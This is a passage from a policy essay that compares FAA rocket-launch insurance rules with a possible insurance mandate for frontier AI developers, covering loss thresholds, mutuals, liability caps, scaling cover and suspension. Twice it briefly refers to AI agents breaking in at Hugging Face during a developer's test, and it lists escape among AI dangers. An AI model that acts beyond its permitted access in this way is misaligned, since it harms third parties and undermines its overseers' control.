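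The one-in-ten-million threshold is a policy choice. In 1996 the FAA thought that a launch from a federal site had at most about a one-in-a-million chance of hurting any outsider. A threshold of one in a million would therefore have set the required sum at zero. The FAA did not believe Congress wanted that, so it chose a threshold ten times lower. The FAA's advisers now recommend one in a million, partly because about 1,000 American launches since 1986 have injured no outsider. That is far too few launches to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-ten-million risk, and several of the advisers represent companies that would pay less under the new threshold.

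### Trying the method on a frontier model

The table follows the FAA's steps and shows what an AI regulator would have to work with at each one.

| Step | Rocket launch | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| List possible accidents and estimate the chance of each | Engineers model failures and flight paths | Developers can list dangers such as escape, theft and misuse, but have no reliable frequencies |
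| Count the people and property at risk | Those near the launch site or under the flight path | Potentially anyone, depending on who uses the model and what it can control |
| Predict the damage | Physical models of falling debris | No comparable model |
| Put a price on the damage | $3 million per casualty, plus repairs | The same prices could apply, but much of the harm may be purely financial |
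| Simulate many accidents | Random sampling from the models above | Possible, but only as good as the guesses behind it |
| Find the loss at the threshold probability | One in ten million per launch | The regulator would have to choose a probability and a period |

The firm in the running example has a 1% chance each year of a $100 billion accident and a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. At a threshold of one in ten million a year, its maximum probable loss would be at least $1 trillion. Even at one in 200, it would be $100 billion. Both figures are far above the FAA's $500 million ceiling, so the ceiling alone would determine the sum. A developer that reduced its worst possible accident from $1 trillion to $1 billion would still have to carry the same $500 million.

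The FAA's definition of harm would also exclude many of the losses AI could cause, because it covers only bodily injury and damage to tangible property. The agents' break-in at Hugging Face might not have counted as a loss.

A regulator that mainly wants to prevent accidents could start from a precaution instead of the worst possible loss. For an accident too large for the firm and its insurer to pay in full, the firm will take the precaution if

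*assets + insurance cover > yearly cost of the precaution ÷ reduction in the yearly chance of an accident*.

This assumes that the insurer can see the precaution and passes on the whole saving. In the running example, dividing $200 million by 0.5% again gives $40 billion, of which insurance must supply $30 billion. The regulator would still have to estimate how well the precaution works, but one precaution is easier to study than every way a model might cause a disaster.

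By the same formula, a small policy would justify little extra spending on precautions. Trout compares two mandates, with coverage limits of $100 million and $2 billion. For a precaution this effective, the first would justify spending an extra $500,000 a year and the second an extra $10 million.

### A broad mandate or a narrow one

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers, and businesses that use their models | The few developers at the frontier |
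| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Harm covered | Many kinds, mostly small and frequent, with the usual exclusions | Named catastrophes, such as failure of critical infrastructure or harm from biological weapons, which insurers may not exclude |
| Who may provide cover | Almost any insurer, including a pure captive | Highly rated insurers only, and no pure captives |
| Who would probably provide it | Competing specialist insurers, and the largest developers' captives | A mutual or a compulsory insurers' pool |

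Trout expects the broad mandate to run smoothly but achieve little. He thinks insurers would wait for claims instead of studying in advance how a catastrophe might happen, and would have to spread their attention across many customers. An industry insider told him that catastrophic AI risk might become one more task for someone already busy. He sees one clear benefit in that insurers would probably exclude AI from their ordinary policies and sell AI coverage separately, so businesses would know what they had bought.

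The narrow mandate relies on the shortage of ordinary cover to create a new insurer. Trout wants the government to encourage a mutual while threatening to set up a joint underwriting association, a pool in which the law can force insurers to sell cover together. Trout expects a mutual to charge much less than a compulsory pool because it would return any surplus to its members, and the lower price gives developers a reason to cooperate. Either organisation would probably be the only seller, so it would be as free as the nuclear pool to be strict and to pay for safety research.

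But a mutual needs money before it can start. Suppose it has five members, each with a $2 billion policy and a 1% chance a year of a full claim. Expected claims are $100 million a year, so one full claim would use up 20 years of premiums set at that level. The mutual would need to start with at least $2 billion, or $400 million from each member, and $10 billion if one flaw could cause full claims from all five at once.

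Trout also wants qualifying insurers to have a strong financial rating, such as an A from AM Best, which rates insurers' ability to pay claims. This would make it harder for members to pressure a mutual into underpricing the risk. But a new mutual with five customers and no claims history might not earn such a rating unless its members contributed several billion dollars. If the rating took a year, the law would need temporary arrangements to avoid stopping every developer in the meantime.

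A ban on pure captives may be easy to evade. A developer could buy a policy from a highly rated insurer that passed nearly all the risk back to the developer's own captive, an arrangement called fronting. The law would therefore have to require the outside insurer to keep a substantial share of the risk.

A compulsory pool would need a fair price. If a regulator set the price too low, the insurers' other customers might subsidise AI developers. If the pool set its own price, it could overcharge developers that were not allowed to operate without it.

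Naming the catastrophes in law forces insurers to study them, but the insurance might not cover a disaster nobody had thought of. Trout suggests requiring insurers, perhaps with the government, to look systematically for new threats. The regulator would then need the power to add a threat to the list, and insurers would need time to price it.

### Why a mandate depends on liability

Insurers have no reason to price harm for which a developer is not liable. Weil and Arnold (2025) warn in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that developers might escape liability through gaps in existing law, new legal shields, federal laws that override state ones, or weak enforcement.

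For example, a developer with a 1% chance each year of a $2 billion accident would pay a fair premium of $20 million for full cover. If the law protected it from three-quarters of the claims, the fair premium would fall to $5 million, although the accident would be just as likely and the regulator would still hold a valid certificate for $2 billion. A precaution that halved the risk would then save the developer $2.5 million a year instead of $10 million.

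The choice between strict liability and negligence matters especially if there is only one insurer. Trout explains that courts deciding whether a company was negligent tend to compare its conduct with that of the rest of its industry. A sole insurer would want every developer to meet the industry's standard, but would have less reason to pay for research that raised it, because a higher standard could make all its customers easier to sue. Under strict liability, research that prevents accidents reduces claims whatever the rest of the industry does.

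Insurers could also save money by lobbying for weaker liability laws. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people counter this lobbying, that courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured, and that a study of earlier American reforms found surprisingly little influence from insurers. These points are less reassuring about a mutual than about other insurers, because its owners would be the companies that victims might sue.

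Congress would also have to decide who pays for harm above the policy limit. The SAFETY Act, an American law, caps the liability of companies that sell approved anti-terrorism technology at the amount of insurance the government requires them to carry. A similar rule for AI would benefit rich developers, because one with $100 billion of assets and a compulsory $2 billion policy would never have to pay victims from its own money.

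Launch companies get a smaller version of this benefit, because the government pays its layer before the company has to use its own assets. For frontier AI, the government should pay only after the developer has used up its insurance and most of its own money. Trout's argument that a cap need not make developers less careful applies only to a high cap, and $2 billion would be far too low.

### Scaling the sum and reopening the policy

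Trout suggests that the required cover could grow with a developer's activities, which would make it more affordable for small companies. A regulator could measure training compute, capability or deployment, but it would learn each at a different time.

The regulator knows the planned compute before training starts, so it can use that to decide who needs cover at first. Once a model exists, the regulator could test its capabilities and raise or lower the sum, or require cover from a developer whose small model turned out to be dangerous. Deployment, meaning who uses the model and what it can control, changes throughout the year, so developers would need to report on it regularly. A regulator might, for instance, require $500 million of cover during training and internal testing, $1 billion for an ordinary release, and $2 billion once the model's agents could operate critical infrastructure.

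The sum should also fall when a developer makes its model safer. Launch companies can lower their requirement by choosing a more remote site or a safer design, but the FAA's advisers complain that they cannot see enough of the calculation to plan for this. The FAA refused their request for full access to reports from its safety contractor. An AI regulator should publish its formula, even though this would make it easier to game.

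**Changes during the year.** Under Weil's plan, certain events, such as a new frontier training run, would make the insurer reassess a developer. The law could add serious incidents and large increases in what agents may do inside the company. The developer would have a reason to describe any change as routine, so the law should require it to report changes and penalise it for hiding them. Launch companies must already report changes promptly and in writing, and the FAA can revise the required sum until the launch activities are complete.

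The old policy could continue to cover existing work while the insurer reassessed the developer, but new work would have to wait. This would avoid a gap in cover but give the insurer control over the timing of every large training run, so the insurer would need a deadline. The FAA has 90 days to calculate a launch's maximum probable loss once it has the necessary information, which would be very slow for a developer that replaces its leading model every few months.

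A frontier developer's cover should begin no later than the first training run above the threshold, and should include agents that only the developer's staff use. A duty to insure that began when a model was released would have come too late for the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Cover for rocket launches begins when the licensed activity starts, which may be well before lift-off, and the FAA calculates separate sums for the preparations and the flight.

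**Late claims.** A launch company has to keep its cover for only about 30 days after an orbital launch, because any damage is usually obvious by then. Harm from AI may take much longer to appear. Suppose thieves copy a model in 2028 and use it to attack a power grid in 2030, and the victims sue in 2031. Some liability policies pay for harm that happens during the policy year (here, 2030), and others pay for claims made during that year (2031). If the developer closed in 2029 and stopped buying insurance, neither kind would pay.

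A developer should have to buy cover for later claims before it gives up its licence, because the regulator has little power over it afterwards. The law could require ten years of cover, for example. Some claims would still come later, and Trout acknowledges that harm which takes a long time to emerge is always hard to insure.

**Open weights.** Once a model's weights are public, people can keep running it even if an insurer refuses to renew the developer's yearly policy or a regulator suspends its licence. The developer should therefore buy several years of cover before publishing the weights. At the yearly rates of 6–10% that Trout estimates for smaller policies, $2 billion of cover for five years would cost $600 million to $1 billion. The premium might reasonably fall over time if defences improved and the model became outdated.

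### Proof, cancellation and suspension

A launch company normally has to send the FAA proof of insurance at least 30 days before the licensed activity starts. The certificate must list every exclusion. An AI regulator would need the same list, because it might otherwise accept a $2 billion policy without noticing that it excluded autonomous agents. Companies that use something other than insurance must submit evidence of it 60 days ahead and explain how it would pay claims. The FAA's advisers want the agency to accept letters of credit, parent guarantees and surety bonds more readily.

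The Code of Federal Regulations also makes launch insurance hard to cancel. Nobody may end or reduce the cover early without giving the FAA 30 days' notice and getting its approval. The insurer must still pay if the launch company goes bankrupt, and it cannot cancel the policy over a missed premium.

Such rules protect victims, but they could weaken an insurer's control over a careless developer. Suppose a policy requires a developer to keep its test environments off the internet, and the developer does not. If the insurer could then refuse to pay, victims would lose their compensation because of the developer's misconduct. If the insurer always had to pay, the developer would have less reason to comply. The law could make the insurer compensate victims first and then let it recover the money from the developer. A developer with few assets could not repay much, so the insurer would still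 need to inspect it and report violations to the regulator.

A launch company that breaks the rules can lose its licence. It also faces fines of up to $100,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation, according to the Congressional Research Service. At its late-2026 rate of revenue, Anthropic would take in enough to cover one such fine in under a minute. A regulator of AI developers would therefore have to rely mainly on the threat of taking away the licence.

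The FAA "may" suspend a launch licence, which leaves it some discretion, but under the U.S. Code's *Liability insurance and financial responsibility*, an airline's certificate remains in effect only while the airline keeps the required cover. Automatic suspension is a more credible threat for AI because officials would not have to decide, under intense lobbying, whether to act against a powerful company.

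Grounding a rocket harms few people, but shutting down a widely used AI model could disrupt hospitals and businesses that had done nothing wrong. If a developer's cover lapsed, it could first have to stop new training runs, new releases and risky internal tests. If it had not replaced the cover within, say, 60 days, the regulator could order it to withdraw its most dangerous services. The old insurer would have to keep covering existing services during those 60 days, and could charge for this in advance.

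### When no insurer will sell

Under American launch law, the FAA must accept less than $500 million of cover if that much is not available at a reasonable cost, so a shortage of insurance does not stop most launches. The same rule for frontier AI would reduce the requirement whenever insurers became more worried, which is when the public would most want protection.

It would also lead to arguments about what cost is reasonable. The FAA's advisers propose treating insurance as unreasonably expensive if it would make a company uncompetitive in the global launch market. By that standard, an American AI developer could escape much of its duty by pointing to an uninsured foreign competitor.

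Without such an exception, the requirement becomes a ban whenever insurers refuse to sell. The advisers describe a similar problem with launches that carry nuclear material. Insurers exclude nuclear accidents, so a launch company cannot buy the required cover. The advisers want the government to pay such claims from the first dollar if the FAA has approved the payload. This would let launches continue, but taxpayers would bear the risk that insurers exclude.

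Trout considers it a hollow victory if AI development stops only because nobody can buy insurance. Weil is more willing to let an unaffordable premium stop a company. Which view is right depends on why insurers refuse. If they cover four developers and reject a fifth after inspecting it, their refusal is evidence that the fifth is unusually dangerous. If they reject all five, they may simply lack the capital or the data to judge any of them. A rich developer could still qualify if the regulator let it deposit its own money, but a smaller one with better safeguards might have to close.

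Insurers could also leave the market together, as they did with terrorism cover after 2001. After one accident, every developer might then lose its licence at the next renewal, whatever its safety record. The law could provide temporary government cover at a high price, perhaps for six months, while a public body decided which work was safe enough to continue. Otherwise, insurers would make that decision, and AI development could stop because a bad hurricane season had used up their capital, even without evidence that any model was dangerous.
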